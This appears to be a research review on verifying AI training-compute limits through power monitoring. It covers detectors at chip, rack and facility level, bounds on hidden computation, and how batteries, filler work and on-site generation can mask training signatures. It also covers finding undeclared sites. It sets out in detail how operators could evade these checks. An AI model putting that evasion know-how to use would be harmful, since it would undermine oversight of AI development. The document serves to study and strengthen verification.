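How much this dilution matters depends on where the operator puts the hidden work. A month-long run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 1,000 H100s, which is a tenth of this site's load. If those chips fill whole racks, the run accounts for nearly all the power of about 31 racks. A rack sensor would then get a much clearer signal than the building's meter, and the site would need only about one sensor for every 30 chips. If the operator scatters the run across all the racks, each rack's reading is as diluted as the building's, but the chips have to exchange results over longer distances.

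Distance from the chip also removes fast changes in power. Gargiulo and Kulp found that almost all of the signal at the chip lies below 20,000 Hz and that the phases of training differ most below 200 Hz. A facility meter that takes ten readings a second can show only cycles of up to 5 Hz. In the disguise that is hardest to detect, the dip that reveals it lasts about a twentieth of a second, and such a meter would average most of it away.

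The building's meter also has an advantage, because the slow rhythm of training becomes strong only when many chips work together. Kimpson and colleagues found that it changed the power draw of a single A100, which never has to wait for other chips, by only 0.4% from about 370 watts, compared with about 30% in their simulated large run. The chip probe and the facility meter therefore rely largely on different evidence, so success with one is weak evidence that the other will work.

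A sensor farther from the chip can also pick up side effects. Rahman and Tajdari measured a desktop computer's power at the wall socket and compared it with the GPU's own power counter during 49 workloads. For ordinary work, the wall reading rose by 0.97 watts for each watt the counter reported. But some disguises made the computer's main processor work much harder. The rest of the computer then used 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work. The GPU's counters didn't register this extra power, so a meter on the whole server could expose a disguise that looks convincing in the GPU's readings.

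There is less evidence about racks. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) monitored the power draw of a supercomputer rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory while it ran scientific programs. At best, 97% of their identifications were correct and they found 95% of the runs they were looking for, even with background noise. So programs can be recognisable from a rack's combined power draw, but these programs were not AI training, and nobody was trying to disguise them.

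Sensors are harder to install closer to the chip, because a technician has to open the server to clamp a probe around a GPU's cable. The H200 in both probe studies was a plug-in card with its own supply cable. Many large training servers instead mount their GPUs on a shared board, so the GPUs have no separate cables to clamp. Even on the plug-in card, the probe missed the current the GPU drew through its slot.

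A verifier who only needs to catch large runs might not have to monitor every chip. If a hidden run uses 1,000 of a site's 10,000 chips and the verifier puts probes on 50 chips chosen at random, the chance that at least one monitored chip is in the run is 99.5%. For a job on eight chips, the chance is about 4%. This works only if the operator can't keep the run away from the monitored chips, for example because it can't tell which probes are recording. At Kimpson's overall false-alarm rate, 50 probes would produce nearly six false alarms an hour.

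### From one chip to a cluster

Both probe studies used a single GPU, and the largest machine in the telemetry study was one eight-GPU server. None of these studies shows how a detector would perform when thousands of chips train one model. Evidence from the eight-GPU servers suggests large runs may be easier to recognise, since the chips have to communicate. However, servers in a cluster exchange data over slower networks than chips inside one server do, and Rahman and Tajdari say this would change how evasion works.

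Neither Kimpson nor Gargiulo and Kulp tested whether a reference recording made on one chip also works for other chips of the same model. Kimpson made the reference recordings on the same chip that the monitor later watched, and Gargiulo and Kulp had only one H200. If a reference works across chips, inspectors could record each permitted job once. If it doesn't, they would have to witness recordings on every monitored chip, and repeat them over several days.

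The permitted work was also much simpler than a real service. Kimpson's 168-million-parameter model fits easily on one chip. The largest models have to be split across many chips, which communicate regularly even during inference, and this could make permitted work look more like training. Rahman and Tajdari tested inference with models of up to 671 billion parameters but did not test a service shared by many users, which they list as a notable gap.

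Researchers have so far used models to get from measurements of one server to estimates for a whole building. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, recorded the power draw of H100s every tenth of a second during training, fine-tuning and inference, then used a simulation to scale the results up to a whole facility. This helps engineers plan a data centre's electricity supply. But a verifier can't use it to learn which details of the power signal survive the real wiring and power equipment, because the simulation has to assume which ones do. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on many GPUs with an external meter, but say they don't yet have the hardware.

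## Whether power draw shows how much computation ran

To enforce a compute threshold, a verifier also has to know how many operations a training run used. Baker and colleagues outlined how to estimate this by measuring the chips' power over time, multiplying it by the number of operations they complete per joule, and adding up the results. They thought the errors might be small for any given workload, but warned that operations per joule depend on the type of work, temperature, cooling and hardware wear. An operator who is hiding computation won't reveal what work the chips are doing.

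In November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues, including Baker, calculated how much computation an operator could hide because of this uncertainty. They measured the Nvidia A100, a predecessor of the H100. In the worst case, a power reading can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the chip could have done at full speed in the declared number format.

### Why one reading fits many workloads

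The calculation starts from the same power equation as before, now with values that change over time:

P(t) = r(t)F(t) + P₀(t).

The meter measures only P, so it can't separate the rate of computation, F, from the energy per operation, r, or the overhead, P₀.

Number format has the largest effect on r. A circuit that multiplies 32-bit numbers switches far more transistors than one that multiplies 8-bit numbers. The data also matter, because a transistor uses energy mainly when it switches. Repeatedly multiplying zeros switches almost no transistors, while multiplying numbers whose bits flip at every step switches many. Fetching numbers from distant memory takes additional energy. A higher supply voltage, which chips generally need to run at a higher clock speed, also increases energy use.

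Kimpson and colleagues measured three of these effects by multiplying large grids of numbers, or matrices, which is the main arithmetic in AI models. They tried every combination of five number formats, six kinds of data and two memory arrangements. They couldn't control the chip's clock, so they estimated the figure for voltage from the physics of such chips.

| Property of the work | Highest energy per operation, relative to the lowest |
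|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 times |
| Data values | 1.88 times |
| Where the numbers sit in memory | 1.04 times |
| Voltage (estimated) | about 1.5 times |

Energy use ranged from 0.786 picojoules per operation for 8-bit zeros to 19.5 for 32-bit numbers chosen to flip as many bits as possible. One kilowatt-hour could therefore power anywhere from 1.8 × 10¹⁷ to 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Memory has little effect here because matrix multiplication reuses each number many times after fetching it. Accessing main memory uses about a hundred times as much energy as accessing memory on the chip, so the effect would probably be much larger for work that does little arithmetic on each number.

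Other researchers have also found that data values affect power draw. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reviews measurements in which an A100 drew 67% more power when it multiplied random numbers than when it multiplied constant ones. It was also about 4% slower, so each operation used roughly 74% more energy. The paper also cites other experiments, some of them repeated on the H100 and two other GPU models, in which data values changed power draw by up to about 40%. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) suggests that bit flips cause this effect.

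### Two limits on hidden work

Suppose an operator declares D operations over some period and secretly runs H more. The total energy is

E = r_D D + r_H H + E₀,

where r_D and r_H are the average energy costs of a declared and a hidden operation, and E₀ is the overhead energy. The verifier knows E and D, but knows the other quantities only within a range. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the meter is accurate and that the declared work really ran, which the verifier would have to check separately.

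Hidden work can only add energy, so only a high total is suspicious. But the verifier has to allow for an honest operator whose declared work costs the most it plausibly could, r_max per operation, with overhead also at its highest. A cheating operator whose declared work costs only r_min, with overhead at its lowest, can spend the difference on hidden work without raising an alarm. The most that this energy can pay for is

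H = [(r_max − r_min)D + ΔE₀] / r_H,

where ΔE₀ is the gap between the highest and lowest overhead, and r_H now stands for the lowest possible cost of a hidden operation.

Hidden work also needs time on the chips. Let M be the number of operations the machine could complete at full speed in the declared format, and let h = D/M be the share of that capacity used by the declared work. The declared work takes at least a fraction h of the time, leaving at most 1 − h for hidden work. If the hidden work uses a format that runs γ times as fast, it can complete at most (1 − h)γM operations in that time.

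If the declared work takes half the period and the hidden work runs in a format twice as fast, the free half has room for as many operations as the machine could run in a full period in the declared format, since (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1. With less declared work or an even faster format, hidden work can exceed 100% of the machine's declared capacity.

The covert-compute bound, β, is the smaller of the two limits as a fraction of M:

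β(h) = min[ h(r_max − r_min)/r_H + ΔE₀/(r_H M), (1 − h)γ ].

As the declared work grows, the operator has more energy use in which to hide undeclared work but less time to run it. At full declared use, no time is left for undeclared work, so β is zero. The operator chooses how much work to declare, so a verifier has to plan for the value of h at which the energy and time limits meet and β is highest.

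### The A100 measurements

For declared work in a 16-bit format, the energy used per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, almost entirely because of the data. To find the range of overhead, Kimpson and colleagues took 25 readings of an idle card in various states, from before it had loaded any software to just after it had finished heavy work. The card drew between 62.9 and 96.2 watts. Allowing for 5% meter error widened the gap between the extremes to 41.2 watts.

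To measure how much energy hidden work uses, the researchers ran a fixed amount of declared work in a ten-second window, then added increasing numbers of 8-bit operations and recorded how energy use rose with the number added. Each added operation took about 0.53 picojoules, and they used the lower confidence limit of 0.51. This is less than the average energy per operation, because the average includes the idle power that the card draws whether or not it does any hidden work.

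At its published peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a single A100 could complete 1.12 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. If the operator declares 42% of that, the declared work alone could use anywhere from 144 to 287 watt-hours. That 143 watt-hour range, plus 41 watt-hours of uncertainty about idle power, leaves 184 watt-hours that could go to hidden work. At 0.51 picojoules each, that is enough energy for about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ hidden 8-bit operations, or 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity for the hour. The chip could fit them into the remaining 58% of the hour because its published 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak. Even if the operator declares no work, the uncertainty about idle power could cover hidden operations equal to 26% of the 16-bit capacity.

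The figure of 1.16 is a ceiling calculated from separate measurements. To find out how much an operator could hide in practice, Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of runs on another A100. Both runs in a pair completed the same number of declared operations and used about the same energy, but one also did hidden work. The cheating run passed if its energy stayed within three standard deviations of the honest average. The largest hidden workload to pass was 0.41 of the chip's capacity, and its highest reading was within 1% of the alarm level.

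If a verifier knows only the total energy used and the format of the declared work, the most computation an operator can hide is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16 of capacity. The upper figure covers only the narrow range of clock speeds that the A100 happened to use. An operator who deliberately changed the clock speed could make the energy used by declared work more uncertain and perhaps reduce the energy needed for hidden work, which would raise the upper figure.

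### What would tighten the bound

Kimpson and colleagues then calculated how far the bound falls as the verifier learns more or makes further assumptions. Each row of the table includes the conditions from the rows above it.

| Added condition | Who has to provide it | Bound (β) |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier confirms the number format of the declared work | The operator, by allowing a check | 1.16 |
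| The verifier knows the clock speed and memory use | The operator, the chipmaker or a new kind of sensor | not calculated |
| The verifier re-runs the declared work and measures its energy cost | The operator, by handing over code and data | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as a measured AI workload | Nobody: it is an assumption about the violator | 0.071 |
| The chips stay loaded with software and data throughout | Nobody, though inspectors might be able to check | 0.059 |

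The first row means that a power meter alone can't establish even the bound of 1.16. If the verifier couldn't confirm the format, the energy needed for the declared work would be uncertain by a factor of 25 instead of two.

Re-running the declared work removes most of that uncertainty, since the verifier uses the same data and can measure the energy per operation directly. The remaining uncertainty comes from differences between the verifier's chips and the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s, and the energy per operation agreed to within 2–3%. Their figure of 0.34 assumes a gap of 0.05 picojoules per operation. A gap of 0.2 picojoules, which might occur between different makes of chip, gives 0.54.

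Kimpson and colleagues tested only a handful of cards, which may be more alike than those in a real data centre. *PRISM* (2025) measured how long the same matrix multiplication took on more than 20,000 Nvidia GPUs in production clusters and found variation of 1.64% to 14.04%, though these figures are for time, not energy. Random differences between individual chips should largely average out across a whole site, but differences in cooling or firmware that affect every chip would not.

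In a later paper, Kimpson writes that the bound "tightens sharply" once the verifier can re-run the declared work, but this is true only if the verifier also knows the clock speed the operator used. Otherwise the operator could have used a different speed and voltage, which changes the energy the work uses by a factor of about 1.5, and the bound stays near 1. Kimpson and colleagues mention three ways to learn the clock speed: the chip could report it in a form the operator can't falsify, the site could fix it by policy, or an antenna beside the rack could pick it up from the chip's radio emissions. They judge that none of these is ready for use.

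The fall from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from an assumption about what the hidden work is. The 8-bit operations that use the least energy multiply zeros, which produces nothing useful. For a more realistic figure, Kimpson and colleagues ran part of Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, on real text. The two versions they tested used 2.54 and 3.21 picojoules per operation, about five or six times as much as multiplying zeros, so the same spare energy can power only about a fifth as many hidden operations. But these were two configurations of one already trained layer, and a violator might find a way to do useful work with less energy.

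The last condition excludes idle readings from a card that had not yet loaded any software or data, because a card busy with declared work can't be in that state. This lowers the bound to 0.059, about 70% of which comes from uncertainty about overhead. If a trusted sensor measured the overhead directly, the bound would be 0.030.

A meter on a whole building would also measure cooling and other equipment, which would make the overhead more uncertain. By the same formula, an extra 100 watts of uncertainty per chip would raise the tightest bound from 0.059 to about 0.18. Kimpson and colleagues don't extend the bound to many chips, partly because the operator chooses how to divide the declared work among them.

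Baker and colleagues had already given an example of why that choice matters. Suppose one server can do 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B in a given time, while another can do 200 of A or 100 of B. An operator could claim that each server did the job it is worse at, which would account for only 200 operations, while completing 400. They would counter this by requiring operators to assign jobs to servers efficiently.

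### Whether hidden training needs 16-bit numbers

Kimpson and colleagues also consider a verifier who assumes that hidden training must use 16-bit numbers. This removes the advantage of a faster format and raises the minimum energy per hidden operation from 0.51 to 0.76 picojoules. The bound falls from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 if the verifier has also re-run the declared work. They call the assumption reasonable because they think pretraining a frontier model with 8-bit integers is not viable.

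Evidence from smaller models counts against that view. *INT v.s. FP* (2025) trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters using an 8-bit integer format, and the results almost matched 16-bit training. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe pretraining a model with 1.6 billion parameters using 8-bit integers from the start. Neither result shows that the method works at frontier scale, but a treaty with a low compute threshold would also forbid much smaller models.

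On newer chips, developers already pretrain large models in formats with even fewer bits. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in Nvidia's 4-bit floating-point format, with results close to those of 8-bit training. Nvidia then used the format throughout the pretraining of a later model, described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a still larger run, whose training error averaged less than 0.4% higher than in comparison segments that used 16-bit numbers. Some parts of that model stayed in higher precision, so the run did not get the full speed advantage of 4-bit arithmetic.

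Computing with lower-precision numbers can be much faster. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) reports about 1,930 trillion operations a second on a B200 with 16-bit numbers and 7,700 trillion with 4-bit numbers. The ratio of these speeds, γ, is about 4, compared with 2 on the A100. If nothing else changed, the worst-case bound would rise from 1.16 to about 1.56, because the faster arithmetic would leave time for more hidden work.

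With the tighter restrictions, a faster format makes almost no difference. The verifier's bound of 0.34 would rise only to 0.35, and the bound of 0.059 would stay the same, because the hidden work would use up the available energy long before the available time. But the faster format might also use less energy per operation. In *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025), a smaller Blackwell chip drew about 46 watts in an 8-bit test and 17 watts in a 4-bit one. A verifier would need new energy measurements for each generation of chips before relying on any of these bounds.

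### Whether the worst case is realistic

The bound of 1.16 requires declared work, overhead and hidden work all to use as little energy as possible at the same time. Nobody has shown that one schedule can achieve this. The bound also assumes that both kinds of work run at the chip's published peak speed. At the speeds Kimpson and colleagues actually reached, the 8-bit format was only 1.25 times as fast as the 16-bit one, and the bound falls to 0.91.

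The demonstrated 0.41 of capacity is better evidence of what hardware allows, but it probably overstates how much useful work an operator could hide that way. The hidden operations used 0.54 picojoules each, close to the energy used to multiply zeros. The lower-energy Pythia test used 2.54 picojoules per operation, and at that rate the same energy would have supported useful work equal to only about 0.09 of capacity.

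But the general bound isn't that small, even if the hidden work must be useful. If the verifier can't re-run anything but assumes that hidden operations use at least 2.53 picojoules each, the lower confidence limit from the Pythia tests, the formula gives a bound of about 0.40. That would still allow a large training run.

The lowest-energy case for the declared work is also artificial, since it too multiplies zeros. Operations on ordinary random data used nearly as much energy as operations on the data that Kimpson and colleagues designed to maximize energy use. A verifier who could confirm that the declared work used ordinary data, even without re-running all of it, would therefore have to allow for a much narrower range of energy per operation.

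Kimpson and colleagues use only total energy. If power and overhead can vary freely from moment to moment, a detailed power record gives no more information about the number of operations than the total does. Real chips can't change their power arbitrarily, so a verifier might learn more from how power changes over time, but nobody has calculated how much.

### What this means for a limit in FLOP

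A small fraction of a site's capacity can be a large number of operations. The table applies the bounds to a site with 10,000 H100s, each with a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations a second. It shows how long the site would have to run before a verifier could no longer rule out a hidden run of a given size. The times are only a rough guide because the A100's energy figures may not apply to the H100 and the calculation treats all 10,000 chips as identical.

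| Bound (β) | Hidden 10²⁴ operations | Hidden 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16 (calculated worst case) | 1 day | 3.3 months |
| 0.41 (demonstrated) | 3 days | 9 months |
| 0.34 (declared work re-run) | 3.4 days | 11 months |
| 0.059 (all restrictions) | 20 days | 5.4 years |

For a limit of 10²⁶ operations, even the weakest bound rules out finishing a hidden run at a site of this size in less than about three months. With every restriction in place, such a run would take so long that better chips and methods would have overtaken it. For the limit of 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues propose, the energy total is inadequate even under the strictest conditions, because the site could exceed the limit in less than three weeks. The problem grows in direct proportion to the number of chips at a site.

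Existing rules tolerate sizeable errors too. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explain when EU obligations apply to a developer. Their annex on estimating training compute accepts figures accurate to within 30% and counts every operation equally, whatever its number format (European Commission, 2025). In one example, an image model used 200,000 A100-hours. The Commission assumes that the chips ran at half their peak speed and estimates about 10²³ operations.

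If a verifier had only the run's power total and a confirmed number format, Kimpson and colleagues' formula would allow about 2.2 × 10²³ operations beyond those declared, twice the declared amount. If the verifier also knew the clock speed and re-ran the declared work, the figure would fall to about 7 × 10²². Under all the restrictions, it would be about 10²², roughly a tenth of the declared amount and well within the Commission's margin. But that margin is for honest mistakes in a developer's own estimate, whereas a cheating operator would try to use all of the uncertainty.

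A power total also includes operations that a legal definition may leave out. The Commission counts the computation that a developer uses to generate private synthetic training data, including examples it later discards. It doesn't require developers to count evaluations of the model, failed experiments or results that the chips recalculate to save memory. All of these use electricity, so even an exact total of the operations at a site would not show how many count towards a particular model.

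Baker and colleagues suggest an alternative that doesn't require knowing how much energy each operation uses. The verifier would use electricity meters to count the hours during which the chips are active, then check whether the declared work would take that long at a reasonable speed. The uncertainty is then in how efficiently the chips run. Suppose the verifier assumes that training reaches 50% of peak speed, but the operator secretly reaches 60%. The declared work would take only five-sixths of the time, leaving one-sixth for hidden work. At the same speed, that is 10% of the chips' peak capacity, or 20% in a number format twice as fast.

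This would be a much tighter limit than 1.16, and the verifier would not need to know the chips' voltage or data. However, an honest operator with inefficient software may be unable to account for all its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier base its assumption on speeds developers achieve in practice, and help slower operators improve their software.

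## Whether batteries and on-site generation hide the signal

A facility meter can help recognise training only if the chips' power swings reach it. Grid operators want those swings removed, and data centres have begun to install equipment to remove them. Many sites also plan to generate electricity that never passes through the utility's meter. Data centre operators have ordinary reasons for both changes, but either can weaken a verifier's evidence even if nobody intends to conceal anything.

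### Why grid operators want smoother power

A grid has to match supply to demand at every moment. NVIDIA writes that power stations can take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, while a training run changes its demand about once a second. The repetition is also dangerous because parts of the grid have natural frequencies of oscillation, and a load that repeats at one of them can make the oscillation grow. Jenkins warns that some oscillations from AI training may interfere with equipment at nearby power plants.

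Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) give the ranges of these natural frequencies in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*. Below 1 Hz, distant regions of a grid can swing against each other over long transmission lines. Between about 1 and 2.5 Hz, generators in the same or neighbouring plants can do the same. From about 7 Hz up, the shafts of large turbines can twist until the metal fatigues. The power draw of the training job they recorded on H100 servers fluctuated mostly between 0.2 and 3 Hz. They compare this with an incident in January 2019, when a faulty generating unit in Florida, its output swinging by about 200 MW, drove grid oscillations until operators took it offline. That event caused no serious disruption, but the power draw of large training jobs could swing by much more.

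In *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, Ko and Zhu added seven 1 GW data centres to a model of the western North American grid and let a fifth of each site's load fluctuate. The grid's frequency, which normally stays within a few hundredths of a hertz of 60 Hz, swung by up to 0.2 Hz. Swings on the real grid may be smaller, because the modelled grid was already unstable near 1 Hz before they added the data centres.

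On a second model grid, reducing the data centres' swings by 50% to 90% did much more for stability than increasing the damping of the generators. Beyond a certain point, though, further smoothing helped little. Grid stability alone therefore doesn't require a perfectly flat load, which leaves some variation for a verifier to measure.

### What data centres install

Batteries and capacitors can charge while the chips communicate and discharge while they compute, which evens out the power drawn from the supply. Choukse and colleagues recommend putting this storage in the racks, where it also protects the building's own power equipment. *EasyRider* describes such a rack, in which capacitors and inductors filter the fastest changes and batteries filter the slower ones. A jump that takes milliseconds at the chips is spread over thirty seconds or more at the rack's input. A site can also install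 a large battery system outside the racks, but *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) concludes that controlling one well enough to smooth training loads is still an open problem.

Some chips can limit swings in their own power draw. On Nvidia's GB200, the operator can set a minimum power level and limit how fast the power rises or falls. The chip then uses extra electricity to stay above the minimum while it waits for the network. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, a minimum of 90% of rated power raised a training job's energy use by 10.5%. That is the highest minimum the GB200 allows, and its power can briefly exceed the rating by 10%, so the power can still vary over a range of at least 20% of the rating.

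Operators can also run filler work, calculations that serve only to keep power use up during the pauses. Choukse and colleagues built a version that slowed training by less than 5%. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* reports that filler on a working cluster "completely mitigated" the pulses from training and slowed the work by less than 3%. The cluster's routine readings are averages over a second, which hide a one-second cycle. If the result comes from those readings, it shows only that slower pulses disappeared. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a review, treats changes to the workload as a supplement to equipment, so a large site may well combine several methods.

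Grid rules are only starting to address the swings. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) issued an alert in May 2026 after observing sudden drops in demand from large sites and oscillations that develop within seconds (NERC, *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update*, 2026). The alert lists seven actions for grid companies, but they are not mandatory and carry no penalties (Morgan Lewis, *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations*, 2026). In November, NERC sent a proposal on computing loads to the federal energy regulator (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

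Other recent rules deal with a different problem, data centres that disconnect when the grid has a fault. Texas approved such "ride-through" rules in July (DiGangi, 2026). PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes much of Virginia, proposed similar rules in November (PJM, 2026).

Utilities can set their own limits on power swings. Choukse and colleagues give the example of a utility that lets a 100 MW job vary by only 10 MW, a limit the GB200's power floor can't meet alone. Pressure to reduce swings can also come without a numerical limit. *EasyRider* says that some data-centre projects have failed to get approval because training might destabilise the grid.

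These pressures apply mainly to large sites. *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal* (Howland, 2026) reports that MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, defines a large load as one above 50 MW in its proposed requirements. An operator who heavily smoothed the power draw of a 10 MW site would need another explanation, such as protecting the building's own equipment.

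### How much smoothing a detector can tolerate

Partial smoothing may do little to hide training. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated power equipment that removed half of the swing near a run's cadence, their tracker lost at most 2% of runs. The tracker uses only the relative strength of fluctuations, so equipment that shrinks them all equally leaves the line from training just as clear, until they become so small that the meter's random error hides them.

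In the simulation, the irregular part of a training load was about a thousand times as strong as the meter's error on a power spectrum. Spectral strength grows with the square of the swing, so smoothing would have to remove about 97% of the swing to make the two equal. By this rough estimate, training would remain recognisable after the 50% to 90% reductions that Ko and Zhu studied, or if a 100 MW job's swings were limited to 10 MW. The estimate is optimistic, because real storage smooths fast changes more than slow ones and may add patterns of its own. The verifier would have to recalibrate the detector with the equipment running.

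Storage like *EasyRider*'s could remove more than 97% of the power swing. If it acts like a 30-second average, at most about 1% of a one-second cycle would get through. A job on 50,000 GPUs that swings by 28 MW at the chips would then swing by at most about 0.3 MW at the grid connection. Whether a meter there could still detect the cycle would depend on the meter's precision and on how steady the rest of the building's load is. Kimpson and colleagues accept that a store large enough to flatten the load completely would erase the signature, but they did not simulate one.

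Total energy use remains visible in every case, because a battery returns the energy it stores, apart from losses. Slow changes in power draw are also hard to flatten. The batteries in a typical backup supply last only minutes, so the difference between day and night would still appear in utility records. A site that claims to serve users but draws the same power at all hours may be worth questioning, although its operator could honestly be filling the quiet hours with work that no user is waiting for.

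Filler work and power floors make the energy total harder to interpret. If a site uses 10% more energy than its declared work needs, the total alone can't show whether the extra went to filler or to undeclared computation.

### Metering behind the storage

Kimpson and colleagues suggest two ways around storage. The verifier can put a meter between the storage and the chips, where the swings are still intact, or on the storage itself. To see why the second option works, let G be the power from the grid, C the power drawn by the chips and B the power flowing into the battery. Ignoring losses,

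G = C + B.

If G stays constant, B has to fall by as much as C rises. A battery that hides a 28 MW swing from the grid therefore produces a 28 MW swing in its own cable. For a run with a one-second cadence, that swing repeats about 86,000 times a day. At a site that runs only inference, the battery's power would fluctuate irregularly. The verifier could run the same detector on B or C, with the same minimum meter speed.

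Both options are fairly simple if the storage serves the whole site or a row of racks, because the meters stay outside the racks and few are needed. Storage inside the racks is harder to meter. A site with 10,000 chips has about 310 racks, each with its own store, and the verifier would have to open racks to put sensors on the store or between it and the servers. Many rack power supplies already contain a metering chip, but the operator owns it. In the 100 MW cluster, this chip measures the power entering the rack and reports one-second averages, which are too slow.

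As with probes on single chips, the verifier could monitor a random sample of racks. If a job occupies 90% of the racks, a sample of three would have a 99.9% chance of including at least one that runs it. If the job occupies 10%, the verifier would need to sample about 40 racks for a 99% chance. Nobody has yet tested the tracker on readings from single racks.

Moving the meter doesn't help against filler work or a power floor, because both even out the power that the chips themselves draw. The GB200's floor leaves a large enough swing that the tracker would probably still work. Good filler could leave a much smaller one, and the verifier would then need more detailed readings from beside the chips. An agreement could avoid this by asking operators to smooth their load with storage, which a verifier can meter.

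### Electricity the utility doesn't supply

Utility records miss power generated on site. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centres, though developers may never build much of it. In a case study of Anthropic, the group estimates that on-site gas will supply 2.5 GW, about a quarter of the power the company has contracted for.

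A utility has no consumption record for a site that generates all its own power. If a 100 MW site generates 75 MW itself, it looks like a 25 MW customer. Sites with backup generators can also drop out of the records without warning. On 22 July 2026, data centres drawing nearly 3.9 GW switched to their own generators after a routine disturbance on PJM's grid, the largest such transfer in PJM's history. A verifier who relied on utility records would have seen that demand disappear, even if the chips kept working.

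On-site generation also gives operators a stronger reason to install storage. A few turbines supplying one data centre have far less inertia than a whole grid, so the same power swing disturbs them more. A site may therefore both bypass the utility's meter and smooth out the power swings from training.

The fuel a site burns is also evidence of how much power it generates. If generators turn 35% of the fuel's energy into electricity, a 10 MW site burns about 690 megawatt-hours of fuel a day. That is roughly 65,000 cubic metres of natural gas, or 69,000 litres of diesel, which would take about two tanker lorries. Fuel records can't show a power pattern that repeats every second, but a verifier could use a gas supplier's records instead of the utility's to estimate total energy. The estimate would be less precise. If the verifier knew only that the efficiency was between 30% and 40%, the same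 amount of gas could generate anything from 8.6 to 11.4 MW.

Generating power on site also produces more heat. A 10 MW site supplied by the grid gives off about 10 MW of heat. If it runs its own generators at 35% efficiency, it gives off nearly 29 MW, which should make it easier to find with thermal satellites.

Permits are less dependable evidence because the rules differ from place to place. Idaho National Laboratory's *Power System Implications of Operating Large Loads* (2025) describes a Texas law that requires large users to disclose backup generation that could cover more than half their load. West Virginia lets data centres with at least 90 MW of critical computing load generate power independently of regulated utilities, and exempts them from many local zoning and permitting rules. A government hiding its own site could keep the permits secret, but it would still have to deliver fuel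 and remove the heat.

### Where the meter has to sit

At a declared site, the verifier can account for on-site generation by measuring power where it enters the computing halls, after the grid and generator lines join. The best measuring point for recognising training depends on what other equipment the site has installed.

| Equipment at the site | Where a meter would show the rhythm of training |
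|---|---|
| No storage or generators | At the grid connection |
| On-site generators | Where the combined supply enters the computing halls |
| Battery for the site or a row | Between the battery and the racks, or on the battery |
| Storage inside the racks | Inside the racks, between the store and the servers, or on the store |
| Power floor on the chips | In any of these positions, but more weakly |
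| Effective filler work | Possibly nowhere outside the servers |

Power monitoring can be a robust way to recognise training only if the meter is between the chips and every generator and large energy store. Inspectors would have to recheck the wiring whenever the operator changes the power equipment.

The faster instruments that utilities are adding don't remove this requirement. Jenkins recommends combining phasor units with waveform recorders to monitor oscillations and help utilities check compliance. But a recorder at the grid connection measures a site's demand after storage has smoothed it, so the better the smoothing works, the less the recordings can reveal about training. If operators put storage in the racks, as Choukse and colleagues advise, a verifier will need the right to open those racks, even to recognise a very large run.

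## Finding undeclared sites with power records, satellites and informants

A power meter is useful only at a data centre the verifier knows about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten compare ways of finding the others. They divide enforcement of an AI treaty into three tasks: monitoring known chips, tracking newly made chips, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as compute thresholds drop.

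The table shows what each kind of evidence can reveal about sites of four sizes if the operator is not trying to hide them. The last column gives the time a site would need, at 40% of its peak speed, to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power records | Satellite images | Human sources | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (100 MW) | Very large load with few look-alikes | Very large cooling plant | Many builders, suppliers and staff | 7 hours |
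| 10,000 (10 MW) | Visible, but similar to other large steady loads | Cooling towers unusual for so small a building | Fewer people and documents | 3 days |
| 1,000 (1 MW) | Similar to a large hospital or cold store | Cooling equipment common on ordinary buildings | Small staff, little public profile | 29 days |
| 100 (100 kW) | Similar to millions of businesses | A container with ordinary air conditioning | Perhaps a handful of people | 290 days |

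### Loads that look like data centres

Someone searching utility records for data centres would look for customers whose consumption is high and nearly constant. This would exclude most commercial buildings, which use much less power at night, but not cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges, smelters, chip factories, paper mills or chemical plants. Large hospitals and university campuses also draw a lot of power around the clock.

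Koopmanschap and Barten take their count of data centres from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim, who estimated with 70% confidence that the world had 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW. Pilz and Heim also estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 were above 0.1 MW. They gave no figure for those above 1 MW, but it must lie between the other two. They thought their count of large sites was probably too low, because it missed Chinese facilities and many that companies run for their own use.

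Newer counts cover only AI sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* lists over 500 systems built since 2019, which it estimates is 10–20% of the total. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* (2026) covered 75 large sites by August. These lists can't replace the older estimate, because a utility's records don't separate AI data centres from other kinds. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 figure that more than 80% of data centres' electricity went to non-AI work, so most buildings a search found would contain no AI chips.

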